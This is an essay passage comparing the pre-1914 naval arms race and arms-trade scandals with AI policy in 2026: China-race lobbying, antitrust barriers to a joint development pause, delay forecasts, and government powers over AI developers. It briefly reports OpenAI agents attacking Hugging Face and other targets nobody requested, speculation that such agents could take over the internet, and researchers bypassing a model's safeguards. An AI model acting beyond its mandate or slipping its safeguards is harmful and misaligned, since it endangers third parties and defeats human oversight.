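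The German historian Eckart Kehr made a much broader argument in his 1930 book on battleship building and party politics between 1894 and 1901. He thought the fleet came from a bargain within Germany. Industrialists got orders for steel and ships, landowners got higher tariffs on imported grain, and both got a patriotic cause to use against the socialists. On this view, Britain was almost incidental. Most German historians disliked the book, but Hans-Ulrich Wehler revived Kehr's work in the 1960s. Volker Berghahn then presented Tirpitz's plan as partly a way to protect the monarchy from parliament.

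The landowners do not fit this bargain well. The Reichstag passed the new tariff only in December 1902, more than two years after the second Navy Law, so they would have had to vote for the ships long before getting the tariff. In 1909 they brought down a chancellor rather than pay an inheritance tax to help fund the fleet. Tirpitz also had a strategic aim from the beginning. In a memorandum of June 1897, he named England as Germany's most dangerous naval enemy. The United States and Japan built battle fleets in the same years, so such fleets did not require a bargain with Prussian landowners. Kehr's argument helps explain how Tirpitz found a majority in the Reichstag, but it explains much less well why he wanted battleships. Epkenhans found that the government planned them independently of the firms.

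### What the Royal Commission found

The suspicion continued after Mulliner's career ended. In March 1914 the Labour MP Philip Snowden accused an international ring of arms firms of promoting war scares, and said that members of both main parties held shares in it, according to Papers Past's *The Navy Debate*. After the First World War many people blamed the arms trade for the slaughter. In 1935 the British government appointed a Royal Commission to consider whether the state should take over arms manufacture completely.

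*The Arms Trade on Trial* (Arming All Sides, 2014) describes the Commission's 22 public sessions. David Lloyd George, who had run munitions production during the war, argued for nationalisation. Harry McGowan, chairman of the chemical company ICI, said he had no objection to selling to both sides in a war. One commissioner, J. A. Spender, later wrote that he took the scandals more seriously after hearing the industry defend itself.

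Even so, the Commission largely cleared the firms. It was "not persuaded" that they had fomented war scares or pushed Britain to increase its armaments. The Mulliner affair was the only evidence it had seen that firms spread false reports about foreign programmes. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, read these findings to the Commons (Hansard, 1937).

Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour MP who had given evidence, replied that the Commission had barely investigated the alleged evils. The Commission said in its report that it had not undertaken "a detailed investigation" of them, and he complained that it had excluded all foreign evidence. Inskip answered that it had some power to summon witnesses, and two of its members had gone through one company's files.

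Noel-Baker's complaint about foreign evidence was serious. In April 1913 the socialist Karl Liebknecht had told the Reichstag about a letter from a German weapons company to its agent in Paris. The company wanted the agent to plant a newspaper story that France was doubling its order for machine guns, to frighten Germany into ordering more too.

The Commission rejected a state monopoly as "undesirable", but it called for limits on the trade's profits, more state factories and a minister in charge of supply. The government turned down most of these proposals.

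Jonathan Grant also concludes that arms firms mostly followed demand. His history, *Rulers, Guns, and Money* (2007), is largely about sales to smaller countries, where governments decided to arm for their own reasons and then played the sellers off against each other. After Brazil ordered dreadnoughts from British yards, Argentina ordered two from American yards and Chile ordered two from Armstrong. The builders profited from this rivalry but did not start it. But salesmen also bribed officials, and loans tied to arms contracts let some governments buy more than they could otherwise have afforded.

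### What AI companies want from the China argument

Mulliner wanted the government to buy more, whereas AI companies that warn about China more often want it to regulate less or to regulate others instead.

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that one danger of regulation was that "you slow down American industry" and let China or someone else progress faster. At the same hearing, he also proposed licences for the most powerful models. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, collects Altman's remark about China and similar ones by other executives. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for keeping America ahead, which asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI warned that China would win if American developers lacked that right, which would also have saved OpenAI a great deal of money in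 lawsuits and licence fees.

That year the industry also lobbied for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote an advertisement for the ban that said "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

Companies draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry between America and China. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, argues that export controls will give the Chinese market to Huawei and weaken America's lead. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues for tighter controls. Each position suits the company's business, but the two conflict, so at least one company must be wrong about what would keep America ahead.

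According to Mateusz, two essays from 2024 did the most to spread the idea of a race for decisive power. One was by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The other was by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who later started an investment fund that bets on AI. Later that year a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build an AI that matches people in general ability. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had cited no evidence that China was planning to do the same. This resembles Mulliner's mistake, because the commission treated China's capacity to build powerful AI as a sign of what China had decided to do with it.

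### Leading the Future and Public First

The industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, wants one set of light national rules that would override state laws. NOTUS reported that the fund said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of that year. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $80.8 million in official filings. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million of this, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The fund's own figure includes non-profit groups that don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't fully reconcile the two totals.

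*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the companies' midterm spending as a way to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state law on AI safety. The leaders of the fund that targeted him said that such state laws would help China win the AI race.

Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores's congressional primary. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it be spent on elections, and that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

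Critics say that Anthropic's support for regulation is self-interested too. In September 2025 the company endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A month later David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit the company. Big companies can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than small ones, but SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they don't apply to most start-ups. The accusation is more plausible for Anthropic's support of chip controls, which directly hold back its Chinese competitors.

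This money bought little in November 2026. Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The threat of $8 million of hostile advertising can still deter legislators from introducing bills, but election results don't show that effect.

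### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has warned about the language of an AI race since 2018, when he and Stephen Cave argued that it could be dangerous even if no race existed. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was trying to reach superintelligence first, but that American politicians and companies spoke as if it were. If the Americans race in response, Chinese leaders may well decide that they need such an effort.

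Arbel and Tokson describe the same process as a security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look like threats to another. They also think the idea of a race gives AI companies an excuse for neglecting safety. Like Askell and colleagues, they doubt that the race has a finish line, since rivals soon copy whatever the leader does. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

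The best reply is that the rivalry and the technology exist whether or not anyone talks about them. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, years before Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's essays, and the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022. Advocates of racing add that China would race whatever the United States did. Arbel and Tokson's example also partly supports this reply, because the release of o1 showed DeepSeek what was possible, and would have done so even if OpenAI had never mentioned China.

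This reply works against anyone who thinks the contest is imaginary, but it is weaker against Ó hÉigeartaigh, who can accept that China wants to lead in AI and still doubt that it is rushing to build superintelligence. In 1909 the German fleet was real, and Britain would have built dreadnoughts without any scare, but the scare affected how many it built. If talk about China has a similar effect, we should look for it in weaker safety rules and shorter testing rather than in the existence of the rivalry.

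### Telling cause from exploitation

A firm causes fear if officials would have been calmer without it, and exploits fear if it takes advantage of fear they already had. Outsiders can't easily tell which has happened, because in both cases the firm warns of danger and makes a profit.

A warning from a firm that profits from it is weak evidence, though it may still be true. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is speeding up, and a supplier would warn of this 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. The supplier's warning should raise the official's estimate only to 22 per cent. Captain Jackson was asking for a warning from a neutral observer. If such an observer also warns of a real threat 90 per cent of the time but raises a false alarm only 10 per cent of the time, the observer's warning should raise the estimate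 to 69 per cent.

Private papers are the best evidence of what happened. The Admiralty's files show what officials knew before Mulliner wrote and how little they thought of his letters, so he seems mostly to have exploited an existing fear, or tried to. The German letter about machine guns shows an attempt to create one, but proving that it worked would also require evidence that the army ordered more guns because of the story. For AI, historians would want to know what American officials believed about China before company executives briefed them, and whether Chinese officials reacted to American speeches, to chip controls or to the models themselves, but very little of this is public.

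A company's sincerity about the race is easier to judge when the argument no longer suits its interests. A developer that cites China to oppose safety rules but also wants to sell to Chinese customers probably isn't very frightened. A developer that supports rules that cost it money is more believable. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is an example, if its critics are wrong that the company benefits from the law.

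Officials should also check the claims for themselves, which was easier in 1909. British attachés could walk around Krupp's works and count the new workshops. American officials can test a model once a company shares it, but they depend heavily on the companies to learn what is coming next. An AI executive would therefore have a better chance than Mulliner had of misleading the government about the state of the race.

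## Can competing companies agree to slow down?

Britain and Germany could negotiate limits on battleships without risking a lawsuit. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a deal, and in 1913 Churchill proposed that both countries stop building for a year. Both attempts failed. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a one-year pause, their customers could sue them, and a court might refuse to consider that the purpose was safety.

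The firms that built the battleships were also freer to make agreements with their competitors than AI developers are now. Germany's highest court ruled in 1897 that cartel agreements were binding contracts, so the German warship yards broke no law when they formed their cartel. In the United States, Congress had outlawed such agreements in 1890 with the Sherman Act.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

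Section 1 of the Act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) works out how a court might apply this rule to an agreement to pause AI development.

The court would first ask whether there was an agreement. If OpenAI stops training because it is worried about its own model, there is no agreement. If Anthropic sees this and stops too, there is probably still no agreement, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not prove a conspiracy. But an agreement need not be in writing, and it can be illegal before anyone acts on it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the Justice Department's manual, which treats the agreement itself as the crime.

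If there was an agreement, the court would decide how closely to examine it. Judges treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause looks like a limit on output, since the companies promise each other not to develop or release products.

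Courts don't automatically condemn every agreement to limit output. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to such a limit because teams can't have a league without common rules. This would not help AI developers much, because any of them can sell a chatbot without its rivals' cooperation. They would do better to argue that judges have no experience with agreements to slow AI development, since courts have also given inexperience as a reason for not condemning an agreement outright.

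Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and a court could not make an exception for an industry it considered too dangerous for competition. AI developers defending a pause would therefore have to show that it helped competition in some way, not just that it made disaster less likely.

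Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But harm to outsiders is usually a reason for Congress to regulate an industry, and the engineers could have made the same argument about people who drive over bridges.

Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a pause had cost 20 million subscribers $15 each. The companies would owe $900 million, about five days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Companies of this size could afford that, but they would also face years of litigation and possible suits by state attorneys general, who can act independently of the federal government. Felstead thinks this prospect deters companies from cooperating even where they might win.

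### Three designs for a pause

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, begins with tests for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers hear of the result and stop work on similar models too. Everyone resumes once the developers understand the danger and have adequate safeguards. Felstead considers several ways to organise this:

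| Design | What a company promises | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses alone | Nothing | Low |
| Separate contracts with a common auditor | To pause if the auditor finds that its own model, or a rival's, has failed | Uncertain |
| Formal joint pause | To pause on terms it has agreed with its rivals | High |

A company that pauses alone is safe from antitrust law but has no assurance that others will follow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks they often do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a legal way to influence a competitor, though it probably works better for a cheap practice than for one that costs months of revenue.

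With a common auditor, the companies make no promises to each other. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, and separate contracts don't rule out a conspiracy. In 2015 an American appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five e-book publishers, who had all signed similar contracts with it.

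A formal pause would be the most reliable of the three and the easiest to challenge in court. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, and that each company must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Companies would have to write all this down, along with the penalty for cheating. A plaintiff's lawyer could then use the written terms to prove that an agreement existed, instead of having to infer it from circumstantial evidence. If the companies left these terms out to protect themselves, none of them could be confident that the others had stopped.

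Governments don't face this trade-off. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 named the battleships each country could keep. This detail made cheating easier to spot and created no legal risk for the admirals.

### From the petition to the lawsuit

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause. In July, employees of the leading companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatures. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI helped with the wording, according to Axios.

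The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not promise to slow down. The request was legally much safer than an agreement, because since 1961 the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby the government together, even for laws that would restrict competition.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, largely because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year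 or two spent on making models reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei saw the legal problem with the second step and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

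Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support that day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all of the companies' paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat one of those statements, Amodei's request for a waiver, as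 evidence that the companies knew the risk.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for rules or an exemption, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not call the safety concerns fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

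The public statements alone make a fairly weak case. An executive who praises a proposal has not promised to carry it out. The companies also kept releasing better models that autumn, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show that anyone slowed down. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the companies, though much would depend on whether they spent those weeks comparing safety tests or discussing how fast to go.

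### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November to January because it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

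Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

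Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely words. A lower score is better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

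Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks such as programming. A model can get much better at programming this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

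Navies had the same difficulty. The Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships, but for cruisers it limited only the size of each ship and its guns. The navies then competed in building large cruisers until another treaty limited those in 1930. A tonnage limit at least restricted something that mattered in battle, and governments could tighten the rules when they saw the gap. If companies kept revising a joint limit on their products, each revision would give plaintiffs a new agreement to challenge.

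### How much time a delay buys

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its other research.

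The waiting periods have more effect. Lifland gives median delays to two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability:

| Waiting period | AI automates AI research (Lifland) | AI automates nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
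|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

These effects are small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures depend on the same group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. Still, even a legal requirement to wait 60 days would gain only about four months, well short of Amodei's year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

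The training delay could be worth more than two or three days if Anthropic uses the time well. Better protection against theft of a model's weights, for example, helps whenever the model arrives.

### Collusion, incumbents and China

Many companies have used safety as a cover for keeping competitors out. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit in its electrical code. They argued that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1988. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws.

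Critics also expect a slowdown to protect the companies already ahead. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown.

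Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its terms. Under a limit on ability like OpenAI's, the leaders would stop at the limit while weaker companies caught up. The leaders might still be better off financially, since they could sell their existing models for longer and spend less on replacing them. Expensive tests that every developer had to pass would protect the leaders more directly, because a start-up could not afford the tests as easily.

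The hardest objection to answer is that an agreement between American companies would not bind foreign developers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and rejects a complete stop partly for this reason. Lifland concludes from the short lead that the United States should instead pause quickly and try hard to negotiate with China, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In Lifland's view, the United States should resume only if China insists on racing, and then as slowly as it safely can. The two governments have taken a small step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

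### A statute, guidance or a waiver

Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a dangerous level. Felstead points out that companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A law would also bind a company that refused to join an agreement. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and said that strong rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them.

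Regulators could act sooner by issuing guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and have since held an inquiry into replacing them. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance. One doubted that officials could lawfully weigh safety against harm to competition after the engineers' case.

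Guidance from the Justice Department would not have prevented the September lawsuit, though, because a letter about what the department intends to do does not stop four subscribers from suing.

A waiver written into law could stop private suits too. A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt companies that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI could then warn Anthropic about a new kind of attack, but apparently the two still couldn't agree on when to train. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is probably right about shared tests and incident reports. The difficulty is mostly with limits on what companies build, and a waiver broad enough to cover those would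 also be the easiest to abuse.

### Were the navies better placed?

Britain and Germany were free to make a naval deal before 1914, but that freedom did them little good. Haldane's talks failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future war, which Britain refused, and because Tirpitz would not give up his new ships. The great naval powers did reach an agreement in 1922, after the German battle fleet had been sunk at Scapa Flow.

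AI companies have two advantages that the navies lacked. Several of their leaders have said publicly that they want to go more slowly, which Tirpitz never did. American companies also live under a government that could make all of them keep to a limit, whereas no authority could do that to Britain and Germany. Within one country, companies may therefore find it harder to make an agreement lawfully but easier to have one enforced. Between the United States and China, the governments would have to negotiate much as Britain and Germany did, but over a product that earns far more and is far harder to count.

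Antitrust law also explains less of the companies' behaviour than the argument over a waiver implies. Although antitrust law stops Anthropic from promising OpenAI that it will wait 60 days before using a new model for research, Anthropic could wait that long on its own. It chose to wait 14 days, even though it thinks 60 should be legally required.

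## Can a government take command of the builders?

On 31 July 1914, four days before Britain entered the First World War, Winston Churchill stopped two private shipyards from handing over battleships to the Ottoman navy. Armstrong had nearly finished the *Sultan Osman I* on the Tyne, and Vickers had the *Reshadieh* almost ready at Barrow. By early September both ships had joined the British fleet, as HMS *Agincourt* and HMS *Erin*. The builders did not resist, and the Ottoman government could do little more than protest.

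American officials have found it harder to command an AI company. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon cut the company off, and the two were still in court in November.

### Two battleships for the Ottoman navy

Churchill had little legal basis for seizing the ships. Britain was still at peace, and the government's legal advisers said that no statute covered the seizure, although the safety of the country might excuse holding the ships for a while. A Foreign Office official wrote that the Admiralty should do what it thought necessary, and that Britain would defend this to Turkey as well as it could. The outbreak of war improved the legal position. The Crown had an old power to take property for the defence of the realm, and international law let a country at war take neutral property on its own soil if it paid.

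Whether Britain meant to pay is less clear. According to Arming All Sides' *Ottoman Navy Scandal*, Churchill promised no compensation, but History Ireland's *Seizure of the Sultan Osman and Reşadiye* describes an offer to repay the money in small weekly instalments. In August, Britain offered about £1,000 a day, on condition that Turkey first send home the crews of two German warships that had taken refuge at Constantinople. At that rate, Britain would have needed about eight years to pay for the *Sultan Osman* alone, which had cost roughly £3 million. Turkey gave up its claim in the peace treaty of 1923.

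The seizure caused outrage in Turkey. More than 500 Turkish officials and sailors were waiting in England to take the ships home. Admiral Limpus, a British officer who headed a naval mission to the Ottomans, had ordered part of the Turkish fleet to meet the ships at the Dardanelles, according to *The Impact of the Confiscation of the Turkish Dreadnoughts*. Many Turks believed that public donations had paid for both ships. *Our Dear Reşadiye*, a study of the loans behind the Ottoman navy, treats this as a myth, but argues that the belief limited what the Ottoman government could do that summer. The Ottoman ambassador in Washington had a publicity firm ready to send a film about the seizure around American theatres for six months.

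Turkey entered the war on Germany's side at the end of October. The seizure was probably not the main cause, since Ottoman ministers were already negotiating an alliance with Germany, which they signed on 2 August. But the seizure made the alliance easier to defend in public and let Germany look generous by handing over two of its warships as replacements.

In Britain the seizure was popular. Roads to the Great War (2025) recounts that the *Tatler* printed Churchill's photograph under the words "Bravo Winston" and called the seizure a purchase. The builders also cooperated. When Turkey entered the war, Vickers asked the Admiralty whether it would like the other ships British firms were building for the Ottomans. Chile, a friendlier customer, got better treatment. Britain bought the battleship Armstrong was building for Chile and sold it back in 1920.

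### The Munitions of War Act

Getting the arms firms to make what the government needed for years on end was much harder than taking a nearly finished ship. In July 1915, after a shortage of shells, Parliament passed the Munitions of War Act. It allowed David Lloyd George, the new minister of munitions, to declare any munitions works a "controlled establishment". The owners still owned and ran the business, but they had to pay the Treasury all profit above 120 per cent of their pre-war average and needed the minister's consent to change wages.

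The Act restricted workers even more. It banned strikes in munitions work, sent disputes to arbitration and suspended union rules that held back output. A worker who left without a "leaving certificate" from the employer could not take another munitions job for six weeks. Workers hated the certificates, and the government abolished them in 1917.

Britain also built its own munitions factories, but it never had to nationalise Armstrong or Vickers. The government controlled their orders, profits and labour, which gave it most of what ownership would have, and their managers still ran the firms.

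### Powers in Washington and Brussels

No American law gives officials this much control over AI developers, but they have several narrower powers. The simplest is to refuse to buy. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI. The clause compels only companies that want the contract, and the leading developers earn a tiny share of their revenue from defence work.

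Under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, the president can require a company to accept the government's orders and fill them before anyone else's. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. The government could probably use this law to make a developer sell it access to a model, or to make a cloud company give it computing power ahead of other customers.

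The Act probably could not make a developer drop its limits on use or retrain a model. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are such terms, and the government could reply that the rule covers only terms like price and payment. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* says it is still unclear how the Act could have applied to Anthropic.

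Export controls have had the most dramatic effect so far. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The June 2026 ban on foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order arrived on 12 June, three days after the models' release, with no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

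The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic meanwhile promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

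Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent chip companies such letters about particular Chinese customers, but a ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented. The department can use this power only to stop a company from supplying something, but officials may get much more from companies by threatening to use it again.

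The model reviews that President Trump had ordered ten days before the ban are voluntary for developers. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also lets developers work with the government to choose which trusted partners get a model first. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the framework voluntary in form, but notes that the government will run classified tests and a review period.

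Nationalisation would give the government full control of the companies, but the president probably can't order it alone. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress did authorise the takeover of the railways in the First World War, and it could do the same for AI companies. The Constitution would then require fair compensation. At November's valuation, Anthropic alone would cost $1.5 trillion, well over a quarter of what the federal government collects in a year. A minority stake would be cheaper, like the one of about 10 per cent that the government took in the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

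The European Commission has more orderly powers under the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, inspect the model, and restrict it in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion.

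The Commission has to give reasons for its decisions, and companies can challenge them in the EU's courts, whereas the Commerce Department did not publish its June order. But the Commission can't make a company build a model or supply an army, and the AI Act does not cover military uses. A company that found the demands intolerable could also leave the European market, while an American company would find it harder to escape the US government's authority.

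### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later made Claude Gov for them, with fewer restrictions than the commercial version. By January 2026 the agencies could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The fullest account of what followed is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

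In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on killing without supervision and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill unsupervised, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would do little to protect Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

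The Pentagon held that the armed forces, under an elected president, decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception, which nobody would want to do in the middle of a battle. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, so the argument was mostly about who would have the final say.

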